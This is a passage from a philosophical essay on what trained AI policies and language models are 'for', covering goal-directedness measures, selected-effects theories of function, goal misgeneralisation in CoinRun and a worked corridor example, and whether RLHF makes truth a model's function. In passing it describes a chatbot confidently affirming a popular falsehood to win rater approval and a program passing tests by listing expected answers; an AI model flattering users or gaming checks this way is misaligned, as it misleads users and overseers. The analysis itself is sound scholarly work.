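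The view still allows for some failures. If the policy falls into lava on its way to the right, going right remains the best explanation of its behaviour as a whole, and the fall is one of the mistakes that ε permits. But a mistake that happens every time becomes part of the behaviour that the objective has to explain. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. We can describe it perfectly well as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, so it isn't broken if its function is whatever objective best explains its behaviour.

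Steve has a similar worry about the compression proposal. We may be able to model a heart well as the product of optimisation for pumping blood, but he doubts that this captures the idea that the heart is *supposed to* pump blood. Ramana suggests that when something works for things we care about, it is supposed to go on working. This would explain why a thermostat stuck at 20° is broken, since people want to choose the temperature. The CoinRun policy's run past the coin would also be a failure if people care about coins. But the standard then comes from what people want, much as it does on the intended-use view, rather than from the objective that best explains the behaviour.

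### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

The agents-and-devices method gives a probability that something is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n possible actions, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

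MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

The average is over the situations s that the policy meets and the actions a that it takes. The predictor π_β gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's expected utility and β represents competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes more likely. These probabilities give the most random behaviour that achieves each level of expected utility, so using this predictor assumes nothing about the policy beyond its goal and competence.

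MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average of ln π_β is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. They note that adding a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance would distinguish these two mice.

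When a policy's goal is unknown, we can search for the utility function with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid world where a policy has to reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four and calculated the optimal policy each time. As the goal became easier to reach, MEG for the actual reward fell, because doing well was weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. But the best utility function they found still had a high MEG. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the actual reward did.

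These policies were optimal for the reward, but the objective that best explained their behaviour was narrower than the reward. If a policy's function is the objective that best explains its behaviour, then such a policy has failed if it goes to one of the other goal squares, although it may have received just as much reward.

The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function can refer to. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say there is little point in measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it outputs. But if we leave out the outcome that a policy pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. The score is also averaged over only the situations that the policy meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different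 scores if one early choice leads them to different situations.

Later work has tried other approaches. Everitt and colleagues' measure of how fully a model uses its capabilities starts from a task the researchers have chosen, so it does not search for the objective that best fits the model's behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a method by Xu and Rivera that trains classifiers on networks' internal activity to tell whether their training reward was sparse or frequent. The method treats sparse reward as a sign of goal-directedness.

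Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a maze has no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting cheese and, they say, every behaviour is equally directed at it. This is not much of a problem for MEG, which is zero for all of these behaviours. They also point out that when two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on how the other will reason, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the measure's practical use for policies that interact with people or other policies.

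Their more basic objection is that the same behaviour fits goals described in more or less detail. A tennis player who wins quickly may have wanted to win, or to win in under an hour. The CoinRun policy may be for going right, for going right in levels of this kind, or for going right unless something blocks the way. Further tests could rule out some of these, but we can always write a more detailed description that fits the results. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Abel and colleagues similarly hold that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on a prior choice about what counts as pursuing one.

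Dennett would agree that several descriptions can be equally good, but he thinks the choice narrows as a system becomes more versatile. A simple thermostat's mechanism could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties it to temperature. If we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be hard to find another job it could do without internal changes. By the same reasoning, a language model's wide range of behaviour should rule out more interpretations than a game policy's few moves can, although Dennett holds that, in principle, more than one would always remain.

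## Which of several correlated effects was selected for

A policy's training history can fit several accounts of its function, just as its behaviour can fit several objectives. In every successful CoinRun training episode, the habit of going right took the character to the end wall, made it touch a coin, earned 10 points and helped give the researchers a policy that played the game well. On the selected-effects theory, the habit's function is the effect that explains why training strengthened it. The successful episodes alone can't establish which effect that is, because all four occurred together every time.

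### The frog and the fly

Philosophers usually discuss this problem through the feeding habits of frogs. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the leopard frog, whose eyes pick out small dark things moving at a certain distance and speed but cannot distinguish a fly from a bee or a pellet. Whenever such a thing passes, the frog shoots out its tongue. Where frogs evolved, these things were flies often enough for the habit to feed them. (Real frogs eat other prey too, but the discussion usually ignores this.)

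When ancestral frogs caught flies, they were also catching small dark moving things. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the function of snapping is to catch flies, but has succeeded if the function is to catch small dark moving things. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection does not determine which function is correct, because each snap delivers the same food however we describe it. In *Against Darwinism*, he adds the mocking description "ambient black nuisances". Being a fly and being an ambient black nuisance are coextensive in a frog's habitat if every fly there is such a nuisance and every such nuisance is a fly.

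### Selection of and selection for

In 1984, Elliott Sober used a child's toy to show how to separate correlated properties. The toy is a cylinder with two perforated layers inside, and the upper layer has the larger holes. It contains small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls. After some shaking, the red balls are at the bottom. The toy has selected both red balls and small balls, since they are the same balls, but it selected them for being small. A small green ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large red one would not.

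*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, so both traits spread when hearts spread through a population. But only pumping helped the animals survive, so there was selection for pumping and merely selection of thumping.

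Fodor replies that we still need to know what makes such claims true. The claim that hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping implies something about cases that never arose, such as silent hearts that pump. He considers two things that could settle what would have happened in those cases. One is somebody's intention. If Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, she is selecting for their price, even if the zinnias that sell best all happen to have elaborate roots. But natural selection has no intentions. The other is a law about which traits win, and he doubts that there are any, because whether a trait helps depends so much on circumstances. Being green may hide an animal on a green background but not on a brown one. Fodor concludes that the theory of natural selection cannot determine which of two traits was selected for when they always occur together.

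Many critics took this to mean that there is no fact about which trait causes success. In a reply added to the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) call that view preposterous. They accept that scientists can separate two linked causes by experiment, but argue that natural selection cannot, because it involves no experiments and depends only on the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for both traits.

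The toy involves no experiments either, yet size determines which balls fall. Fodor concedes this, saying that the toy's structure determines what would have happened to other balls. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not do the same. A heart's pumping delivers oxygen to the muscles, but its noise does not. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) adds that biologists can investigate such mechanisms by disabling one of two genes that always occur together and observing how the animals do. This answer seems right, because a process can depend on one property rather than another even if nothing in the process recognises the difference.

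Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "causes success", they say, the theory explains why a trait causes success by the fact that it causes success. But the theory is supposed to explain why a trait is common now, and the trait's effects on earlier generations can explain that without circularity.

### When every candidate was a cause

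Sober's distinction rules out thumping as a function, but it does not settle what the frog's snap is for. The frog got fed both because it detected a small dark moving thing and because that thing was nutritious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of a longer causal chain. A gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake. The antelope can then move to higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture, so it is healthier and leaves more offspring. Each step helped the gene spread, so there was selection for the whole chain.

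Philosophers have mostly tried to shorten such chains to say what an animal's inner signals represent, since many of them base representation on function. Neander starts from what the animal can respond to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so on Neander's account the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving. The visual system also responds to light reaching the eye, but it does so as a means of responding to the object, and in such cases Neander takes the signal to represent the object. This rule does not imply that the signal represents food, because it applies only to things the visual system responds to.

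On this account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misperceived anything. A frog can still be wrong, for example when brain damage makes it snap at an experimenter's hand.

Millikan starts instead from the systems that use the signal. The tongue and the rest of the feeding system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so for her the signal represents frog food. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) explains the general idea with the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to food. The dance has to correspond to the location of the food because the bees that watch it can't do their job otherwise. But food was not the only thing that mattered to the frog, since an infected fly or a nearby crow might have killed it. Critics say that Millikan's account therefore gives the signal an absurdly detailed content, something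 like "food that is not infected, with no crow about".

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, for which the two accounts give very different answers. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation allowed some of them to detect red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see it. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state that red causes in them represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. On Neander's theory, it represents red. Pietroski points out that the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag even if someone planted it among a crowd of snorf.

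The kimu resemble the CoinRun policy, which runs to the far end of a level even when the coin is elsewhere. Neander's account is about what the animal or policy responds to, and Millikan's is about what had to be there for the response to succeed. We can use both accounts for a policy, as long as we don't use the answer to one question as the answer to the other. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, allows that it is often vague what natural selection or learning selected for, but holds that the vagueness is local. It may be unclear whether the frog's snap is for catching flies, food or dark specks, but nobody thinks it is for cooling the tongue.

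Other philosophers ask what would have evolved if the correlated effects had occurred separately. Frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles if flies had looked like them, but would not have evolved to snap at dark specks if the specks had all been pellets. Snapping is therefore linked more robustly to flies than to dark specks, so on this view its function is to catch flies.

Artiga makes two objections to this reply. First, Sober's test changes one property of the balls and leaves the toy unchanged. But if we change what flies look like and leave the frog unchanged, the frog starves, just as it does if we keep their looks and remove their nutrients. To get the desired answer, we have to imagine a different frog as well. Second, the answer then depends on matters that seem irrelevant. Suppose flies had lacked a protein that frogs need. Whether frogs would have switched to other prey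 depends on how hard that prey is to catch, which can hardly determine what actual frogs are snapping at. Philosophers have proposed many other solutions since 1990. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* rejects the earlier ones as unsatisfactory and proposes another.

### What the code would have rewarded

In reinforcement learning, someone usually wrote the rule that determines the reward. In CoinRun, touching the coin earns 10 points, and we can apply this rule to levels that never occurred in training. The agent would still earn the points for touching a coin in the middle of a level, but it would earn nothing for reaching the end wall of a level with no coin. Touching the wall is therefore like the thumping of the heart, because it accompanied success in training but did not contribute to it.

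Fodor accepts that a known mechanism can settle what a toy selects for, and a reward rule is such a mechanism. So even if he were right about natural selection, his argument would not show that there is no fact about what training selected for.

When the designers' intention and the reward rule disagree, the rule determines which actions training strengthens. One might treat the designers as breeders, since Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that in artificial selection we can simply ask the people involved which trait they wanted. But a breeder normally picks the plants, whereas designers write a rule and leave a program to apply it. Suppose Granny wants zinnias that sell, but tells an assistant who knows nothing about the market to keep the ones with the longest roots. If long-rooted zinnias stop selling, the assistant will go on keeping them. Next year's plants will have been selected for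 their roots, even though Granny wanted zinnias that sell.

To tell which effects training selected for, we need a record of which effects occurred during training, as well as the rule for which of them earned points. Suppose the rule also awards 10 points for touching a gem, but no training level contained one. Touching a gem then never strengthened any habit, so training did not select for it.

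The rule may also not depend on any of the features we are interested in. In the maze where policies learned to reach a yellow line, we might ask whether training selected for reaching yellow things or for reaching lines. If the program stores one object as the goal and only checks whether the mouse has reached it, neither colour nor shape affects the reward. Reaching a red gem would have earned the same reward if the gem had been stored as the goal. In that case, training selected for reaching the goal object, and a policy's preference for yellow things or for lines is part of how it learned to find that object.

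When the reward comes from a neural network that predicts people's preferences, researchers can't read the rule directly, but they can run the network on two replies that differ in one respect, such as whether they agree with the user, and compare the scores. When people give the ratings themselves, researchers can show them similar pairs, though the answers may vary from day to day.

Researchers can also test what training would have produced under other conditions by retraining with the coin in varied places, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs. But Artiga's second objection still applies. If the retrained policy goes to the coin, that may be partly because coins are easy to see in this game. How easily a policy could have learned something else does not determine what earned reward in the original training run.

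### From going right to the designers' aim

Once we exclude side effects such as touching the wall, a chain of effects remains. Going right led to touching the coin, which led to reward, and the reward was supposed to serve the designers' aim. We still have to decide which effect in this chain is the function of going right.

Going right did cause reward, just as detecting dark specks did cause the frog to be fed. But going right led to reward only by bringing the character to the coin. Under the same rule, a character that went right and missed the coin would have earned nothing, while one that reached a coin by going left would have earned the full 10 points. This is a good reason to say that the function of the habit of going right is to reach the coin.

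The same reasoning seems to imply that the function of going right is to obtain reward rather than to reach the coin. If someone had deleted the line of code that awards the points, touching the coin would not have strengthened any behavior. If the points had come from touching a flag instead, training would have strengthened whatever behavior led to the flag.

In 1995, Goode and Griffiths raised a similar problem about animals, which Artiga discusses. A polar bear's coat is warm. Natural selection would not have favoured the coat if it had been warm without improving the bear's fitness, but would have favoured it if it had improved fitness in some other way. By this test, there seems to have been selection for improving fitness and not for warmth. Goode and Griffiths think this is absurd, because warmth is how the coat improved fitness, so the two descriptions are not rivals. They think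 each description suits a different science. A neuroanatomist can say that the frog detects dark specks, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a population geneticist that it detects things that improve its fitness.

Artiga objects that what a frog represents would then depend on the interests of whoever is studying it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain how representation arises in nature, but a less serious one for someone describing a policy. An engineer studying the network can describe a habit as a tendency to go right, and another studying the training algorithm can describe it as something that raised reward, without contradiction.

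There is still a reason to say that the habit of going right is for reaching the coin rather than for obtaining reward. In any policy, every disposition that training strengthened because of its effects raised reward. "Obtaining reward" is therefore historically accurate, but it does not distinguish going right from a chess program's habit of protecting its king. "Reaching the coin" identifies how this habit obtained reward. The two descriptions can also disagree about whether the habit succeeds if the route to reward changes. Suppose a fault in a later version of the game awards 10 points for touching the end wall. If the habit then obtained reward without reaching the coin, it would succeed at obtaining reward but fail at reaching the coin.

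The designers' aim has a weaker claim. It explains why they wrote the rule, but the program, like Granny's assistant, applied only the rule.

The designers' aim can also affect selection when they choose among trained policies. Suppose they train 20 policies, try them all on unfamiliar levels and keep the one that plays best. Their choice selected for good play on unfamiliar levels, because such play helps to explain why that policy still exists. Within the policy, the reward selected for habits that led to coins. A policy and its habits can therefore have different selected effects, so we have to say which we mean.

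### A corridor with a coin and a marker

Even when we know exactly what training selected for, we may not know what the policy learned to follow. We can calculate both in a small example. A policy starts in the middle of a corridor and chooses once between left and right. Every training level has a coin and a wall marker at the same randomly chosen end. Going to the coin earns a reward of 1, and going the other way earns nothing.

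The policy receives two numbers. The coin feature c is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The marker feature m is twice as strong, perhaps because the marker takes up more of the image, so it is +2 or −2. The policy is logistic, which means that it adds up the features, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and turns the total into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c·c + w_m·m))

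Both weights start at zero, so the policy is equally likely to go either way. Let p be the probability that it goes to the coin. It earns a reward with probability p, and the policy gradient rule then changes each weight in proportion to 1 − p and to the strength of its feature. The average changes are

Δw_c = α · p(1 − p) · 1

Δw_m = α · p(1 − p) · 2

With α at 1, the first average update raises w_c to 0.25 and w_m to 0.5. When the coin and marker are both on the right, the total is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, and the policy goes to the coin about 78% of the time. The marker's weight stays twice the coin's throughout training. When the weights reach 1 and 2, the total is 5 and the policy goes to the coin 99.3% of the time.

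If the coin is on the right and the marker is on the left, the total is 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, so the policy goes to the marker about 95% of the time. The marker's feature is twice as strong and has twice the weight, so the marker has four times the coin's influence.

The reward rule does not mention the marker. Training strengthened the marker's weight because following the marker led to the coin, so on the selected-effects theory the weight's function is to bring the policy to the coin. The weight fails to perform that function when the marker and the coin are apart. In Neander's terms, however, the policy is mainly responding to the marker, as the kimu respond to red.

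If we make the coin feature the stronger one and change nothing else, the weights become 2 for the coin and 1 for the marker. The policy then goes to the coin about 95% of the time when the two are apart. The reward rule, the training levels and the policy's success rate at every stage of training are the same as before. Reward depended on the coin in both cases, so selection did too, but whether the policy learned to follow the coin or the marker depended on which feature was stronger.

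Suppose the marker is at the wrong end in 2% of training levels, the same share that greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. A policy that always follows the marker earns 0.98 on average, and one that always follows the coin earns 1. This difference is small and takes a long time to affect what the policy learns. In the rare levels the two features have opposite signs, so success there raises the coin's weight and lowers the marker's. At the start, the ordinary levels raise the marker's weight 49 times as much as the rare levels lower it.

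As the policy improves on the ordinary levels, p(1 − p) shrinks there and the rare levels have more influence on the updates. With α at 1 and exact average updates, the policy reaches the coin in about 99% of ordinary levels after 20 updates, but in only about 7% of the rare ones. It needs nearly a thousand updates before it goes to the coin more often than the marker in the rare levels. A real network has far more parameters and learns from samples, so these numbers would not apply to CoinRun. But if the designers of the corridor policy stopped training after 100 updates, the policy would almost always follow the marker, although the reward had favoured the coin from the first update.

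## Whether language models are for prediction, approval or truth

In the corridor, one reward rule that anyone could read applied throughout training. Developers train a language model in stages with different standards, so its history offers several possible functions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. It isn't, though many people believe it is. The chatbot says yes in a friendly, confident paragraph, and the user rates the reply highly. The reply may be a success if the chatbot is for predicting text, because people often make this claim. It is a success if the chatbot is for winning approval and a failure if the chatbot is for telling the truth.

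### What each stage strengthens

In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage from a huge collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

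Suppose that 60% of the texts in which someone asks about the wall continue with "yes" and the other 40% with "no". The average loss on the reply is

−[0.6 ln p(yes) + 0.4 ln p(no)]

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of about 2.77, and training would push it back towards the popular wrong answer.

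Developers then usually tune the model on instructions paired with good responses. The model is still learning to predict text, but people have now selected the text for its quality. Next, developers train the model on people's preferences, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model predicts people's ratings of responses.

Suppose raters approve of "yes" 70% of the time and of "no" 50% of the time. As long as the model sometimes says "no", "yes" earns more than the average reward, so on average the updates keep raising its probability, even beyond 0.6. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which keeps that probability below 1. If the raters had looked up the answer and approved only of "no", the same procedure would have made the false answer, "yes", rare.

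### Prediction and the world

Philosophers have discussed these stages mainly to work out what, if anything, a language model's internal states represent. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents a thing partly because it has the function of carrying information about that thing. A state can therefore be about the Moon only if training gave it a function that involves the Moon, and it isn't obvious how learning to predict text could do that.

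Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat training as a form of selection, in which a configuration of parameters gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. They argue that representing the world may be an efficient means of predicting words. A model that has to continue a physics textbook, for example, would benefit from some internal representation of physics. This is their reply to a sceptic who accepts the selection account and concludes that everything in a pre-trained model is for predicting words.

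Othello-GPT is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited this activity to represent a change to one piece, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This activity plausibly has the function of tracking the board, because it helped to reduce the loss by doing so.

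Even if pre-training selects for states that track the world, the function of the model as a whole may not be to tell the truth. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland, but it has given the most likely continuation. Williams counts this as a success for a model that has had only pre-training, because pre-training does not discourage likely but false continuations.

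Williams also describes a model that starts from accurate information about capitals and then departs from it to imitate someone who is bad at geography. A pre-trained model might do the same with the Great Wall. One of its internal states could track the fact that the wall is invisible from the Moon, while the model answers that it is visible because the person it is imitating would. Both the state and the model would then be performing their functions, although the answer is false.

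Butlin denies that purely predictive models have goals, because their guesses during training, like AlexNet's answers, do not affect which inputs they receive next. People use the trained model to write long texts by feeding each new word back in as input, but the model never learned from the consequences of doing so. Looking ahead at possible continuations would not give it a goal either, if this served only to improve its estimate of the next word. So the model does not achieve a goal by saying "yes", even if that is a successful prediction.

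### Whether ratings make truth a function

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a language model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and whether the model succeeds at this depends only on text. The ultimate functions are the broader aims it serves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on preferences can give a model ultimate functions of this kind.

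They illustrate this with a simplified case in which judges compare pairs of replies and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, without a separate reward model. In this case, training keeps certain internal states because they carry information about the world that helps the model give true answers. If the trained model gives a false answer, it has failed in one of its ultimate functions, even if the user likes the answer.

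Coelho Mollo and Millière, looking back on the paper in 2026, call this their most straightforward argument. They are less sure that prediction alone can give a model functions that involve the world, and find this most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games. Williams also thinks RLHF can make truth part of a model's task, because raters reject some replies for being false, which never happens in pre-training. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and argues that internal states can become beliefs when training selects them for contributing to truthfulness.

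These arguments depend on what the raters respond to. A rater who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will prefer a reply that says so, even when sincerely following the instruction to prefer true replies. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes fine-tuning as making a model more likely to produce outputs labelled as true, but those labels can be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. It adds that a model may not need states directed at the world to understand things about it.

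We can compare truth and belief in the same way as the coin and the end wall, by asking what the raters would have done if a reply had been true but not believed, or believed but not true. They would have rejected the first and approved of the second, so the reward depended directly on belief. If that were the whole explanation, "yes" would count as a success.

But the facts often influence what raters believe, and therefore which reply they approve, as when they check a reply against a reliable source. Truth and belief are then both causes of the reward, like the steps in the chain that helped the antelope's gene to spread. In the Great Wall example, raters who rely on hearsay would approve of "yes" whatever the facts were, so truth is not a cause of the reward. It therefore seems better to assign functions by subject than to the model as a whole, since a model may be for telling the truth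 about matters its raters checked and for agreeing with them about the rest.

Whether "yes" counts as a malfunction also depends on when it won approval. If the question about the wall never appeared in training, the chatbot may have a general tendency to repeat what most sources say, which training strengthened because it usually gave true answers that raters had checked. In that case "yes" is a malfunction, even though someone approved of it. If raters saw this very question in training and approved of "yes", the model could instead have a narrow tendency to give that answer, which exists because it won approval, and the same reply would be a success. A click of approval after training doesn't change either verdict unless developers use it for more training.

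Raters also reward qualities other than accuracy, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a confident tone may influence them too. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that matter for reward without using the same categories as people. If so, training could have selected a state for tracking something like "claims that raters let pass", which is neither what is true nor exactly what raters believe.

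Butlin mentions that developers use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models, but assesses only the purely predictive ones. It is unclear whether a chatbot trained by RLHF meets his conditions for having a goal. Each word in a reply changes the input for the next, and the rating depends on the finished reply, which suggests that the chatbot has the goal of getting a high rating. However, if we treat a whole reply as one output, as Butlin does with sentences from a translation program, the training looks more like playing a slot machine, because a reply usually doesn't affect which question comes next. Basic direct preference optimisation fits his conditions even less well, because the model learns from recorded pairs of replies and its own words never change what it receives.

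If the chatbot does have the goal of a high rating, its answer about the wall achieved that goal, even if the state that produced the answer malfunctioned. A system can therefore achieve its goal even when one of its parts malfunctions.

### A borrowed connection to the world

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the model does not gain the raters' contact with the world. A frog that mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so it bears the consequences of its own errors. With a chatbot, a person who knows the world judges the text, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is derived from the raters', and that RLHF selects for text that satisfies them. By that standard, the answer about the wall presumably succeeds, and it is the raters who are mistaken about the Moon.

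A borrowed standard can still determine what a process selects for, although the contrast with the frog is real. When Granny keeps the zinnias that sell, she is selecting them for selling well, even though her customers set the standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having come into contact with it, because they learned of it from others. Borrowing is a bigger problem when the source is wrong, as the raters are about the wall.

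Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of words changes as they adapt to weak gravity and lethal air, but the model still generates suggestions to step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model tracks text about a world, not the world itself. On the selected-effects theory, though, the model would keep its functions on Mars, as a zebra's stripes do in a zoo without flies. Its function could therefore involve the world, and the suggestions could be malfunctions. The example does show that the model, unlike the settlers, cannot correct itself by going outside.

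Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain kinds of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the chatbot's "yes" is neither true nor false, so it cannot succeed or fail at telling the truth. It can still win approval, because the rating depends on how the user understands the words.

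*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects training history as the source of these functions. It holds that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is whatever it contributes to that, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have known this, but forming those structures was still the minerals' function because it served the Romans' purpose for the concrete.

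This view combines intended use with Cummins's idea of contributing to a larger system, and adds the standard of failure that his account lacked. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions malfunctions when it says the wall is visible, even if its raters approved of that answer. If a novelist uses the same model to write lines for a misinformed character, the same answer is a success. The argument for the view is partly practical. Researchers who study a network's internal workings usually want to know how its parts contribute to the tasks people now use it for, which may differ from its training tasks.

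The account is less convincing for components that never did anything useful. Suppose one part of the network has only ever made the model agree with popular errors. This part doesn't help answer factual questions, so that isn't its function and it can't malfunction by failing to do it. The chatbot would then be malfunctioning even though none of its parts were.

### When a program checks the answer

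Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program may compare the final number with a stored solution, run the model's code on test cases, or check whether each step of a proof follows from the rules. People still choose the problems and write the checks, but an answer can earn reward without a rater believing it.

A sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it is, so training strengthens the production of valid proofs because they are valid. Cojocariu's objection is also much weaker here, because validity is a property of the model's text and the reward responds to it directly. A false answer can still be highly rated if someone mistranslates the problem into the checker's language. The model then earns full reward for a valid proof of the wrong statement, which succeeds at what training selected for but fails by the designers'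 standard. Learning to write valid proofs also does not give a model the function of telling the truth about other subjects, such as the Moon.

Tests of code leave more room for error. If a program is meant to work for every whole number but the tests try only ten, a program that lists the ten expected answers will pass too. Correctness helps explain the reward only if an incorrect program would have failed. Checking only final answers has a similar weakness, because a calculation with two mistakes that cancel out earns full reward, and an otherwise sound one with a slip in the last line earns nothing.

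Some of this training lets the model run its code, read the error message and try again. Its outputs then clearly change its later inputs, so it meets Butlin's conditions for having a goal more easily than a model rated on a single reply.

### Whether reasoning is a function or a by-product

Many models write out a series of steps before they answer. On the selected-effects theory, whether this reasoning has a function or is a by-product depends on whether it helped to produce the answers that were rewarded, even if only the final answer is rewarded. Goldstein and Levinstein include step-by-step reasoning among the capabilities that training did not explicitly aim at. That doesn't rule out a function, since pumping blood is the heart's function and natural selection didn't explicitly aim at it either.

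Over many attempts, reinforcement learning most strengthens the reasoning steps that make a correct answer more likely. Their function is to lead to answers that pass the check. A stock phrase that makes no difference to the answer is a by-product, like the thumping of a heart. Reasoning may already have had a function after pre-training, because a model that can follow the steps of a worked solution is better at predicting the solution's last line.

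It is harder to say how general the function is. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. At first it memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on others. After much more training, it had learned a general method that worked for both and had lost the parts that stored the memorised answers. Correct answers to the unseen sums cannot explain the change, because they never affected the loss. In this experiment, training also penalised large parameters, which favours a compact method over a long list of stored answers. So training did not select the method for its success on new sums, even though that success was very useful.

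Suppose a chatbot learned to reason by training on mathematics and code, and now helps someone interpret a will. According to the selected-effects theory, the function of its reasoning is to reach answers that pass the checks used in training, and its usefulness with wills is a by-product unless it was also trained on similar tasks. If a law firm deploys the chatbot to interpret wills, then on the intended-use view that is its function, and a persuasive misreading is a failure even if the client is pleased with it.

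## Whether failure under distribution shift is malfunction

If a chatbot that learned to reason by training on mathematics misreads a will, it has failed at a task unlike those in its training, but it may not be broken. Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, mentions an outboard motor that stalls because of dirt in the carburettor and another that won't start because its tank is empty. The first motor has a fault, while the second is in working order but lacks the petrol it needs. If the owner has given up boating and uses the motor to weigh down a tarpaulin, it has arguably taken on another function, one that doesn't require it to start.

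The same verdicts are possible when a policy operates outside its training conditions. In a broad sense, a thing malfunctions whenever it fails to produce the effect that is its function, whatever the cause. In a narrower sense, it malfunctions only if the cause of the failure lies in the thing itself. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates a policy that needs repair from one that needs a different environment.

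### The conditions behind past success

Millikan calls the conditions that historically explained a trait's success "Normal", with a capital N to show that she doesn't mean average. Most small fish are eaten by bigger ones, but that is not biologically normal for them. She counts an animal as healthy if its parts could perform their functions in suitable surroundings. If an animal that lives indoors fails to prepare for winter, its ability to detect the season may still be intact.

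Her most detailed example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) explains that the male turns by an angle that depends on the position and speed of the image on his retina, rather than flying straight at what he sees. This puts him on course to intercept a female because females have a standard size and speed. Pebbles and distant birds set off the same chase. A male that pursues a bird follows this rule perfectly and catches no female, although nothing in him is broken. If the wind blows a male onto the right course, he succeeds only by accident, because his ancestors did not succeed that way.

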